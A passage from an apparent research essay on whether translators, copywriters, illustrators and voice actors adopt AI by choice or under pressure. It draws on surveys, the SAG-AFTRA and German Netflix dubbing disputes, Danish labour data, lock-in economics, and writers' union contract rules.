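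The biggest difference is that some buyers of illustration want a person to have made it. Paul Ryding told Creative Boom that his 25th year as a freelancer had been his best, and that he had responded to AI by advertising his work as "handcrafted" and "human-made". Another illustrator's client wanted customers to see that a person had drawn the pictures. Both illustrators volunteered their success stories, so their experiences may not be typical. In the same article, the illustrator Kyle Webster, who had attended six conferences in a year, said that most of the freelance artists he met who had no agent were struggling.

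A company that needs a safety manual in Czech has little reason to care who translated it, as long as the translation is right. It might pay a human translator to guarantee accuracy, but it would stop if it came to trust machine translation. By contrast, someone who commissions a portrait of a character she invented may want an artist's time and attention even if a machine could produce an equally good picture. Illustrators with enough buyers like her can refuse AI and keep working, but those who depend on advertisers with no objection to AI may be little freer to refuse it than Ruth is.

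## How much choice do voice actors have over synthetic voices?

Refusing AI protects voice actors less than it protects illustrators, because a company that has recordings of an actor may be able to generate new speech in her voice.

### How a company clones a voice

Speech generators learn how text becomes sound, and how speakers differ in pitch, accent and rhythm, from many hours of transcribed recordings of many speakers. To clone a voice, the software converts a recording of the person into a set of numbers that represents these traits, then uses them to read new text aloud. Some commercial tools need only a few seconds of audio, according to BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026). A company with hours of an actor's recordings can train the generator further on her voice for a closer match. It can also mix several speakers' numbers to produce a voice that belongs to no real person.

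An actor may license a clone of her voice, a company may clone it without her permission, or a client may replace her with a voice built from other people's recordings. Only licensing counts as adoption, but she can still lose jobs to the other two, and she may never find out that either has happened.

Voice actors had little legal protection against unauthorised clones when IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reviewed the law soon after the 2023 Hollywood strikes. American copyright covers a recording but not the voice itself, and a film or game contract can make the company the legal author of the recording. Some states protect a person's own distinctive voice, but many voice actors perform in voices they invented for a character. A draft federal law would not have protected an actor whose voice a company had altered until it sounded like someone new. European data protection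 law is more useful because it lets people find out how companies use recordings that identify them.

Many actors also made recordings long before anyone could have asked them about cloning. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, by Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, draws on interviews with 20 professional voice actors about losing control of their voices. It gives the example of LibriSpeech, an early collection of speech from hundreds of contributors that helped developers build voice assistants. Someone who agreed to contribute a decade ago could hardly have foreseen software that would compete with her for work.

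### What voice actors report

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit, has asked voice actors about AI in three recent surveys. *The State of Voiceover* received 1,798 responses for its 2024 edition, 1,305 for 2025 and 1,379 for 2026. The 2026 survey was open from 22 January to 22 February. NAVA recruited respondents through social media, Facebook voiceover groups and its own contact list, so actors with a grievance against AI may have been more likely to take part.

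In the 2026 survey, 21% of respondents (about 290 people) said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices. NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026) gives this figure in the text, but its headline repeats the previous year's figure of nearly 15% (NAVA, 2025). BriefGlance gives 14%, which may be the 2025 figure with the decimals cut off.

A rise of six or seven points doesn't necessarily mean actors were losing work faster. NAVA's 2024 questionnaire asked whether they had "ever" knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice. If the later surveys kept that wording, someone who lost a job in 2024 would have said yes in both 2025 and 2026, so the share could rise even if fewer actors lost work each year.

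Actors also can't always tell why work has stopped. In NAVA's 2026 results, some said a client had told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, and some had heard a synthetic version of their own voice. Others said only that a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, which could have happened for another reason. An actor who never gets an audition because the client used a synthetic voice has no way of knowing that she should report the loss.

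BriefGlance reports that nearly a third of voice actors had been asked to license their voices for AI, often for a one-time fee. This figure is doubtful, because NAVA's releases don't include it and BriefGlance's article reads like a rewritten press release. If it is right, about two-thirds had never had to decide. NAVA's releases also don't report how many actors agreed, how many had their voices cloned without permission or how much licensed voices earned, although NAVA added a question about earnings in 2026.

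British voice actors were pessimistic about their industry in 2025, but less so than the year before. *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025) surveyed subscribers to a voiceover website and found that 58% called the industry unhealthy, 30% were neutral and 12% called it healthy.

### Why sign something you would like everyone to reject?

Suppose ten actors each earn $5,000 a year from a company that makes training videos. (The figures are invented.) The company offers one of them $10,000 for a clone of her voice, which would replace all ten. If she refuses, it will make the same offer to the other nine. Each actor expects to lose $15,000 of work over the next three years if any of them signs.

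| Her position after three years | Someone else would sign | Nobody else would sign |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| She refuses | −$15,000 | 0 |

She should refuse if she is sure the others will too. If she is sure that one of them will sign, refusing costs her the $10,000 fee and protects nobody. If she is unsure, her decision depends on *p*, the chance that someone else will sign. Refusing costs her *p* × $15,000 on average, so she does better by signing if *p* is above one in three.

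She would be right to sign even if each of the other nine were very likely to refuse. If each has only a 5% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, which is high enough to justify signing. If she signs and the others refuse, the ten actors would together lose $150,000 of work in return for a single $10,000 fee.

The company needs only one actor to sign, because a clone can do any amount of work, so refusing works only if almost every actor refuses. Translators who refuse post-editing can at least leave an agency short of people. If the company could also use a voice from an existing library, *p* is close to 1 and an actor gains by accepting any fee, which makes it hard for her to bargain for a high one.

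With a large enough fee, she would sign even if she trusted everyone else to refuse. In this example, $20,000 would be enough because it exceeds her own loss of $15,000. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a technology company's advertisement offering up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work on an AI project, in an industry where a national advertising campaign might pay $6,000. It would be odd to call someone who eagerly accepts this offer an involuntary adopter, even if other people later lose work to her clone.

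The example also depends on the clone replacing paid human work. An advertiser might instead want 10,000 versions of an advertisement, each greeting a different customer by name, which nobody would pay an actor to record. A clone made only for this would take no paid work from her colleagues, so she could license it without contributing to a collective trap.

### Do the survey answers fit?

In 2025, 60% of NAVA's respondents said they would be open to having a synthetic version of their voice made ethically. This is weaker evidence against a trap than it seems, because "ethically" could mean almost anything. An actor in a trap, who would prefer that nobody licensed a voice, might also say yes if she thinks clones are inevitable and would rather receive the fee than see someone else get it. It would be more revealing to ask actors whether they would license their voices if the client would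 otherwise hire a person.

NAVA's summaries of written comments contain both attitudes. In 2026, actors said that synthetic voices could help people with disabilities and that they expected good pay for the use of their own. They also said they didn't trust the AI industry but that it was "seemingly here to stay". Anyone who believes it is here to stay has set *p* close to 1. The 2025 comments included the view that AI should not exist in artistic spaces. That view is missing from the 2026 list, but NAVA condensed the comments, so its absence may not reflect a real change of mood.

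Some actors welcome the technology. *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (O'Brien, 2024) describes actors "leaning into the technology to give themselves an edge". Since that edge is over other actors, even willing adopters may put pressure on their rivals. Carin Gilfry, NAVA's vice president, told MarketScale that there was a place for synthetic voices and voice clones, but she worried most about people using actors' voices without permission. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany* points out that a replica can also help an actor who falls ill partway through a production, because the producers may not have to recast the role.

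### What American actors won

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike against major video game companies in July 2024, with AI as the main unresolved issue. It suspended the strike in June 2025, and about 95% of the members who voted approved the new contract in July. The contract requires companies to get an actor's consent before they use a digital replica of her, tell her how they intend to use it, and pay her for its use.

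Actors can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without this right, a company with replicas of its cast could keep producing dialogue, which would weaken the strike, the union's main means of defending the rest of the contract.

SAG-AFTRA has made separate deals for members who want to license their voices. *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads* describes the union's agreement on consent and pay with Narrativ, an online marketplace for AI audio advertisements. The union reached another agreement with Ethovox, a company owned and run by voice actors that is building a general AI voice model. Ethovox's chief executive, Cissy Jones, has also appeared at NAVA's fundraisers to protect human voices in games. Her work at Ethovox is consistent with supporting those fundraisers if her objection is to companies taking voices without consent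 or pay.

These contracts make licensing more voluntary, but they do much less for an actor who refuses. If a studio outside the contract uses a synthetic voice built from the voices of Ethovox's contributors, those contributors have agreed, but the studio doesn't need consent from the actor who loses the job. Still, in Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026), the union's executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, calls collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. He has some reason to say so, since the game actors got enforceable rules within a year of going on strike.

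### The German refusal of Netflix's terms

In June 2025, before German dubbing actors began their dispute with Netflix, the company agreed with their union, BFFS, that it would need an actor's explicit written consent to use an AI replica of the actor's voice. According to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026), the union deliberately left pay for AI uses out of the agreement because it had no reference point for a fair rate and didn't want to settle on a bad one.

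Netflix's new contracts at the start of 2026 included a clause allowing it to use recordings to train AI. The voice actors' association VDS said the clause didn't specify whether actors would be paid, and that a large majority were refusing to sign. Netflix replied that they had misunderstood how it intended to use the recordings. According to the association, Netflix also said it would show programmes with German subtitles instead of dubbing if the boycott continued.

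An actor who signs this clause isn't adopting AI, because she still performs every line herself. But a company can train a voice generator on her recordings without paying her an extra fee or making a recognisable copy of her voice. Her recordings might then help to displace her by producing a generator that competes with her for work.

The two organisations disagreed about whether refusing was wise. According to heise's *Netflix Dubbing*, the union BFFS, which has over 4,300 members, warned that actors who refused would lose roles and fees. Ricardo Richter, the German voice of Josh Hutcherson, said the union's AI rules gave him security. A law firm hired by the association VDS, which has fewer than 700 members, had concluded that central clauses of the Netflix contract were invalid and that a general clause could undermine the consent rule.

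BFFS commissioned the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke to review that opinion. In *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*, Wandtke (2026) argued that German copyright law does not invalidate a clause merely because it is unclear or unusual. VDS members criticised his seat on the union's advisory board, but BFFS told heise that he had no part in the negotiations.

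Wandtke's account of consent is close to Nozick's account of voluntary choice. Wandtke holds that consent to the commercial use of one's voice must be voluntary, and that violence, physical compulsion, unlawful threats and deliberate deception would prevent this. He does not list the prospect of losing a role. An actor who signs because she could not otherwise pay her rent could therefore give valid consent on Wandtke's account, even though her choice would be non-voluntary on Olsaretti's.

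Netflix has replaced German voice actors who refused to sign an AI clause. According to heise, it gave the characters Hopper and Eleven new German voices in an animated *Stranger Things* series, and viewers complained. TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* reports that Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused to sign the clause. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Netflix had also changed German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute.

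That month BFFS and Netflix announced a new pay agreement. From January 2027, the annual pot for actors in successful productions will rise from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will contribute to their pensions (林, 2026, *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議*). The consent rule for replicas remains, but the agreement doesn't cover AI training, which was the reason for the boycott.

The new money is also less generous than it sounds. Schock (2026) reports in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that Netflix will divide it among the 15 most successful series and the 15 most successful films. Series get 82.5% of the pot, an average of €41,250 each, which the whole German cast shares. Films get an average of €8,750 each. Actors who refuse the training clause get no new Netflix work, so they won't share in its future successes. The boycott may have made Netflix more willing to pay,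 but the union that negotiated the increase had opposed the boycott.

The actors who refused have had more effect than the ten in the training-video example could expect, because German viewers know a star's usual voice and notice when it changes. Schock reports that several Netflix productions appeared without German audio. An actor who refuses but dubs a Hollywood star can still do so in other studios' films, while one who works mainly on Netflix series could lose most of her income.

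Some actors are now using the law. Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, asked Netflix what data it held on him, and VDS says the answer showed that Netflix had trained AI on his recordings without his knowledge. medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026) reports that he plans to sue, while Netflix says its use of AI complies with the law. Several actors have also complained to Berlin's data protection authority.

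Hesse (2026) reports in *Netflix unter Druck* that VDS has separately asked Germany's competition authority to investigate whether Netflix is abusing its market position. If Netflix is, the pressure to sign comes at least partly from too little competition among the companies that hire dubbing actors. But competition among the actors matters too, since Netflix could recast *Lupin* only because other actors were willing to take the roles.

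## How much of the adoption was forced by competitors?

Competitors force someone to adopt AI if she would have gone without it had they done the same, but she had to keep up with them. None of the surveys of translators, copywriters, illustrators or voice actors measured how many people this happened to. They give a better measure of how many people use AI, and some also included a question about whether anyone had told respondents to use it.

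### The four professions compared

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British association with 12,500 members, asked translators and illustrators whether they had used generative AI in their work and whether they had done so because a publisher or other client asked. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 37% of the translators had used it, and 8% had done so at a client's request. Among illustrators the figures were 12% and 5%. If these answers are right, about a fifth of the translators who used AI, and two-fifths of the illustrators who did, used it because a client asked.

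Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that only 78 of the 787 respondents were translators, so the 8% is about six people. Many of the translators probably translated books for publishers and so dealt less with the agencies that introduced post-editing.

The Society seems to have published no later survey of the same kind. According to Publishers Weekly, a joint report by British creative organisations gives the same percentages for translators' and illustrators' lost earnings. The Stage describes that report as a compilation of surveys from 2023 to 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* partly updates the figures for novelists. It reports that 33% use AI, mainly for tasks such as searching for information, compared with 20% of fiction writers in the Society's survey.

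The table uses later surveys where they exist. A blank cell means that no survey described so far measured it reliably.

| | Use AI | Told or asked to use it | Opposed to it | Main source of pressure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 43% of European independents (2025) | 17% of machine translation users, 4% of generative AI users (2024) | About a quarter feel negative (Quebec, 2025) | Agencies | Fair: many surveys, but few asked about refusal |
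| Copywriters | 74% (2026) | 35% (2026) | 64% would erase it (2026) | Clients and employers | Fair: a yearly survey that anyone in the trade could answer |
| Illustrators | 15% ever (artists' survey, 2025–26); 34% daily (Adobe, US, 2026) | 5% (2024) | 99% dislike it (artists' survey); 25% sceptical or against (Adobe) | Employers, while many freelance clients discourage it | Poor: the samples contradict each other |
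| Voice actors | | | | Companies that buy rights to recordings | Poor on adoption: surveys mostly asked about lost jobs |

The illustrators' row shows how much the results depend on who was surveyed. More than twice as many people used AI every day in Adobe's sample as had ever used it in the artists' survey. Adobe also excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI, which would have removed some of the people least likely to use it.

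### AI is useful and people chose it

If people adopted AI because it helps them, they should use it even where nobody asks them to. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations, including journalists, software developers and marketing professionals (some of whom may write copy), but not translators, illustrators or voice actors. The table shows how AI use varied with what the employer did, among workers with similar characteristics in the same occupation.

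| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% | |
| Provided training | 69% | |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

If encouragement caused the whole difference between 41% and 76%, nearly half the users at workplaces that only encouraged AI would not have tried it otherwise. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the comparison as descriptive because employers may be more likely to encourage AI when their staff are already keen. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found a gap in use between men and women of 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 with it, so encouragement may matter most to people who would otherwise be less likely to use AI.

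Encouragement is also very different from compulsion. Users whose employers encouraged AI reported larger time savings and better quality than users whose employers did not, so many of them may have welcomed the encouragement.

Clients may also buy AI output because it is useful to them, even if no worker has undercut another. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, then sold the games to other participants. An AI working alone wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. In the first study, buyers would pay 47 cents on average to play the AI's improved version of a basic game for at least a minute, and 37 cents for a person's. The AI's games also beat those of 180 people who worked in creative jobs, though by a smaller margin.

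Whether buyers were told who had designed a game made no clear difference to what they would pay. This gives illustrators some reason to doubt that buyers will pay extra for human work, but a stranger's one-minute game is not much like a commissioned portrait. Every human designer in the experiment worked with AI, so the results don't show how people would have done without AI.

Usefulness explains some AI adoption in every profession that uses it, and probably most early adoption by copywriters. It explains less well why so many users wish AI would go away. In Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), 86% of 882 creative professionals used AI, but only 10% thought its overall effect on their industry was positive. Creative Boom concludes that creatives are "adapting under duress", but its article doesn't report any survey question about why they use AI.

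### Clients used their bargaining power

If powerful clients caused the adoption, it should be least voluntary where a few large buyers deal with many sellers, and terms should change when a buyer decides to change them, however many sellers already use AI. Translation fits this pattern well. Agencies cut their rates when they introduced post-editing, and translators with more direct clients reported fairer pay and less willingness to post-edit. The German dubbing dispute also fits, although it was not about adoption.

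Job advertisements weakly support this explanation. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that 18% of creative job postings from medium-sized and large American companies required AI skills in April 2026, compared with 8% of those from small businesses and sole traders. But large companies may simply have bigger AI budgets, and 85% of the postings overall required no AI skills. Copywriters fit the explanation less well, because they use AI heavily but have no equivalent of the large translation agency.

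Bargaining power and competition are also hard to separate. Suppose an agency offers a translator half her old rate to post-edit, and says it will find someone cheaper if she refuses. The threat works only if another translator would accept, which is competition, and if she can't take her services to a better agency, which is bargaining power. If either condition failed, she could refuse, so there may be no answer to how much of her adoption each one caused.

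### Managers followed fashion

Managers might order staff to use AI because everyone is talking about it. If so, we would expect AI policies to have little to do with a firm's circumstances, and some managers to stick with tools that don't help. One apparent example is the boss who told artists to embrace AI even though most departments had found it disappointing. James Folta argues in Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work* that companies are "just keeping up with the Joneses", but this is a columnist's opinion.

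The Danish data are more informative. Among workers in the same occupation, firms' age, size, productivity and other observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged AI use. Similar firms therefore often made different choices, which suggests managers had room to follow their own beliefs. The evidence is indirect, because these characteristics don't include how many of a firm's competitors were using AI.

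If competition forces firms and workers to adopt AI, those that hold out should do worse. In Denmark, there was no sign of this two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official pay records and compared changes in earnings between chatbot users and non-users. They found no difference and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also neither grew nor shrank relative to other workplaces.

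This is fairly strong evidence that Cochrane's treadmill had not reached these Danish employees by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about freelancers, whose prices can change with every job. The Danish employers might also have adopted AI because they feared that rivals would leave them behind, even though this had not yet happened. Such fear is a form of competitive pressure even when it is mistaken, but it is hard for an outsider to distinguish from following fashion.

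### Demand fell for other reasons

Perhaps the pandemic, inflation or tighter budgets reduced the amount of work, and people blamed AI. If so, work should have started to fall before generative AI arrived, and should have fallen just as much in fields where AI is little use. The Stage describes a Creative UK report, based partly on a survey of more than 1,200 freelancers, that attributes the decline in freelance jobs to both the aftermath of Covid and generative AI. Publishers' fees for cover art also stagnated long before image generators existed.

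Early-career employment in Denmark also fits this explanation. It fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. However, a marketing agency can lose work because its clients have started using chatbots, and a comparison based on the agency's own policy would miss this.

Other causes can't explain all of the lost work. Studies of freelancing websites found that writing jobs fell relative to less exposed work after ChatGPT appeared, and Hui and colleagues found similar losses after image generators were released. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research on an image platform where the arrival of AI pictures raised sales but crowded out human creators.

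A fall in demand, whatever its cause, can also make adoption less voluntary. A translator who loses a client to a recession may accept post-editing for the same reason as one who loses a client to AI.

### Where competition fits

If competitors forced the adoption, people should want AI more as their rivals take it up, and those who refuse it should lose work to those who use it. There are hints of this. Several of the Bangladeshi freelancers saw keeping up with AI as protection, and a brand designer told Adobe that colleagues who rejected it were "not gonna be able to get a job eventually". But the designer was making a prediction about other people, and seems happy to use AI.

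Competition also can't force adoption by itself. Workers in most occupations compete with one another, but only 40% of American occupations have at least half their workers using AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). A tool has to be good enough at the job before rivals' use of it becomes a threat.

Of the four professions, copywriters seem the most likely to have adopted AI because of competitors, since they use it widely, mostly dislike it and have no dominant buyer. Even for them, the evidence is circumstantial. For translators, the agencies' decisions explain more, though other translators' willingness to accept the work helped the agencies maintain those decisions. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that illustrators faced strong competition from AI images but very few established artists adopted AI, so competition displaced artists without leading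 many to use it. The role of competitors is unclear for voice actors because too few have reported whether they license their voices, or why.

### Evidence of little harm

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) provides the most reassuring evidence on artists' pay. Makridis used American wage and census data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by their exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70 on this index and dancers about 0.04. If AI had cut artists' pay, composers' earnings should have fallen relative to dancers'. Makridis found little sign of this, although some of his estimates show weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023.

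The index measures exposure to language models, so it is a poor fit for two of the four professions, voice actors and illustrators. Actors score only about 0.18, which makes sense for stage actors but not for voice actors whom a voice clone could replace. The index also doesn't directly measure how well image generators can do an illustrator's job. And if pay fell equally across all artistic occupations, the comparison would not show it.

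The results can also be read less favorably, because hourly pay for artists in exposed occupations may have fallen. Makridis writes in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that these artists earned modestly more in 2023, but that some of the gain faded in 2024 while their longer hours continued. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), he calls the earnings findings "somewhat positive" and warns that the statistical uncertainty is large and the data are early.

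Adobe's surveys are more positive still. The company classed only 10% of nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, Britain and Japan as "deliberate skeptics". But Adobe sells AI tools, and its report describes the undecided middle group as "still reachable", which sounds more like sales planning than research. Its second report does include a less favorable result. Although working creatives were 85.6% net positive about AI, 46.2% of those in the United States were likely to call it a threat to their profession.

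People's feelings about AI also depend on which part of the job it takes over. The Financial Times contrasts translators with experienced software developers, who spend less time typing code and more on coordination, judgement and the larger design, because AI has removed much of their routine work. Post-editing removes the part many translators enjoy, working out how to say something in another language, and leaves them with the checking. A developer who had to adopt AI to keep up with colleagues might therefore be quite happy about it, while a translator under the same pressure would not.

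The contrast between developers and translators comes mainly from a journalist's interviews, and the two groups differ in how they are paid as well as in their tasks. Many developers have salaries, while the translators she interviewed were mostly freelancers, so agencies could pay them less as soon as the work changed to post-editing. If agencies had kept paying the old rate per word, some translators might have found post-editing dull but tolerable.

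### What the surveys have in common

Nearly all the surveys of these professions relied on people who chose to answer, and adding more respondents recruited the same way doesn't correct for that.

Surveys also miss people who have left a profession, which can make adoption look more common than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 translators use AI and 50 refuse, and then 20 of the refusers give up translation. A survey of the remaining 80 would find that 62.5% use AI, up from 50%, although nobody new had adopted it. If the 20 left because they couldn't compete, the survey would miss the people whom competition hurt most, and their departure would look like growing acceptance.

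Respondents are also guessing when they say they have lost work to AI, unless a client has told them so. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), the photographers who said this belonged to a group whose income had risen by 10% in a year. A photographer can lose one job and get a better-paid one, so the share who have lost work is a poor guide to how much income a profession has lost.

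Other respondents may not realise that a client preferred AI work. The professionals in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment expected their games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's, and changed their minds only when they read the AI's ideas.

### A study that could separate the explanations

The experiment in which parents priced an AI subscription could be adapted for workers. Researchers would sample from agencies' and platforms' lists of past and present freelancers. They would ask each person to imagine that either 20% or 80% of her rivals used AI, and that her main client either had no preference or expected her to use it.

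Next, researchers would ask each participant the most she would pay for three months of an advanced AI tool. To encourage honest answers in their study of parents, Bursztyn and colleagues drew a random sum of money for each parent. A parent who had named a higher figure received the subscription, and anyone else received the money, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. They also told parents that the scenario closest to the truth would count. The same rules would work for translators or copywriters.

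These invented averages show how researchers could read the results.

| | 20% of rivals use AI | 80% of rivals use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main client has no preference | €10 | €12 |
| Main client expects her to use AI | €30 | €45 |

The €10 in the first cell is roughly what the tool is worth to her for its own sake. A client's expectation adds €20 even when few rivals use AI, which suggests that the client's bargaining power matters. Rivals' use adds only €2 when the client doesn't care, but €15 when the client does. This is what we would expect if competition works mainly by making a client's threat to hire someone else more believable.

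Workers might also want the tool more because its popularity made them think it was good, so the researchers would need to ask how good they think it is. Then they would ask whether each worker would support a limit on everyone in the profession, including herself, such as a ban on AI in finished work. A worker who would pay more for the tool as her rivals adopted AI, and would also vote for the limit, is probably in a collective trap. A worker who would pay €40 in every scenario and vote against the limit just likes the tool.

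Testing whether managers adopt AI because it is fashionable would require a separate experiment. Researchers could tell some managers that most firms in their industry abroad, with which they don't compete, had adopted AI. If those managers then wanted AI more but didn't rate its quality any higher, pressure from competitors would be a very unlikely explanation.

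## Can a profession reverse the change or stay out of it?

People who started using AI under pressure from competitors might still be able to stop. Competition has locked them in if each of them would lose too much by stopping alone, even though most would prefer to stop. Economists have a narrower idea of lock-in, which comes from the history of the typewriter.

### The keyboard and the railway

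*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. Other inventors soon built machines that avoided the problem, and some sold them with a more sensible keyboard. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, people learned it on QWERTY. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys on a machine was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

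David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. Ordinary employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take her new skill to another job.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a model of how this can happen. In an invented example, translators must choose between two editing programs, A and B, and keep the one they choose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each program becomes more useful as more colleagues use it.

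| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Translator who prefers A | 10 + number of A users | 6 + number of B users |
| Translator who prefers B | 6 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

If A happens to get more than four users ahead, even translators who prefer B will choose A, and B will never gain another user. Once A has 30 users and B has 10, a newcomer who prefers B would get a benefit of 36 from A and only 20 from B. A subsidy worth 5 to each user of B would have made everyone choose B at the start, but it would now have to exceed 16 to attract even translators who prefer B. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that the winning technology need not be the more efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily displace it.

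Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They argued more broadly that economists have little persuasive evidence of markets getting stuck with seriously inferior standards. They have a point, because if ten days of faster typing covered the cost of retraining, a typist could have paid for it herself. David had said that his story was only an illustration and didn't show how common such cases were.

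Railways are a better example of lock-in, because a railway that is alone in changing its gauge can no longer run trains onto its neighbours' tracks. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Existing railways were reluctant to change unless their neighbours did too.

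### Is AI locked in or just cheaper?

AI can spread without this kind of lock-in. As the price per word fell on Cochrane's treadmill, the hourly earnings advantage of using the tool shrank from €50 to €20. The tool therefore became less valuable to each user as more people adopted it, which is the opposite of what happens in Arthur's model.

The difference matters if everyone tries to stop together. If all the railways in a country changed gauge at once, none would want to change back. But translators who gave up the tool together would each be tempted to return to it, so they would have to police their agreement for as long as the tool remained useful.

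Translation may still have some lock-in of the kind David described. Each agency that builds its software, rates and deadlines around post-editing gives translators another reason to learn it. As with the typewriter, the machines are easier to change than the people. An agency could stop sending out machine drafts fairly quickly, but it could not quickly make up for translators who had retired or never trained.

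### What would be hard to undo?

Low prices can trap an individual without trapping the whole profession. If translators as a group produced fewer words, the price should rise again. However, clients can now use a machine without hiring a translator, which limits how far the price could rise.

Suppose a client used to pay €1,000 for a translation of 10,000 words. It can now get a machine translation for free, and it thinks avoiding the machine's mistakes is worth €400. It will then pay a translator at most €400, or €0.04 a word, even if every translator refuses to post-edit. Another client, for whom the same mistakes would cost €1,500, would still pay the old €1,000. If translators gave up AI together, they could therefore restore the old price only for texts in which mistakes are expensive.

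Clients might come to value translators more after a bad experience with AI. Bowker and Rodrigues asked Quebec translators whether this had brought any clients back. The answers were mixed and many respondents were unsure, while reports of lost work were common.

The loss of experienced translators would be harder to reverse than a fall in prices. Almost half of the Quebec respondents had been translating for more than twenty years, and only 2.2% for two years or less, though the survey was sent to members of a professional association and may have missed beginners. Those most likely to retire soon learned to translate long before machine drafts were any good. AI did not cause the workforce to age, but retired translators probably won't return if rates recover, whereas someone who left at 45 to teach might.

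Replacing them requires new translators, who need someone to train them. Bowker and Rodrigues asked how AI tools had affected translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 196 people who answered, 148 said the question did not apply to them, leaving only 48 usable answers.

| Willingness to supervise a student | Share of the 48 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No longer willing | 27.1% | 13 |
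| Less willing | 20.8% | 10 |
| Equally willing | 37.5% | 18 |
| More willing | 14.6% | 7 |

Almost half had become less willing to take interns or had stopped being willing at all. The sample was so small that, even if it had been random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 34% to 62%. The reasons are also unknown. A translator might refuse because a chatbot now translates the simple texts students used to practise on, or because she has too little work to share. The European industry survey also found hints of reluctance to take interns, but its analysts said they did not yet have enough data to call it a trend.

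A shortage of supervisors could directly limit the number of new translators. In Quebec, every degree that the professional association accepts for the title of certified translator must include a placement. Money could help, and a Canadian government programme already pays up to half the cost of a young person's short-term job at a business, or 70% at a non-profit. Universities can also run simulated translation agencies, in which students do every job from managing projects to post-editing. So it seems premature to treat the shortage as permanent.

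Translators who stay could also lose some of their skills. One hint comes from a warning that Bursztyn and colleagues gave to parents, which described students who scored worse without AI after using it. But those students were still learning, and someone who has translated for twenty years may forget very little. None of the surveys of translators tested whether post-editors had become worse at translating from scratch.

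### Contracts that protect refusal

American film and television writers have won the clearest right to refuse AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, negotiates one contract with the major studios, and after its 2023 strike the union added rules on AI to that contract. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a company cannot require a writer to use AI software. A writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent, and the company must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material.

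Another rule makes it much harder for studios to introduce something like post-editing. A company can't give a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer. Under a similar rule for translators, the agency that cut Petr Čermoch's subtitling rate would have had to keep paying him the full $5 per minute to correct a machine translation.

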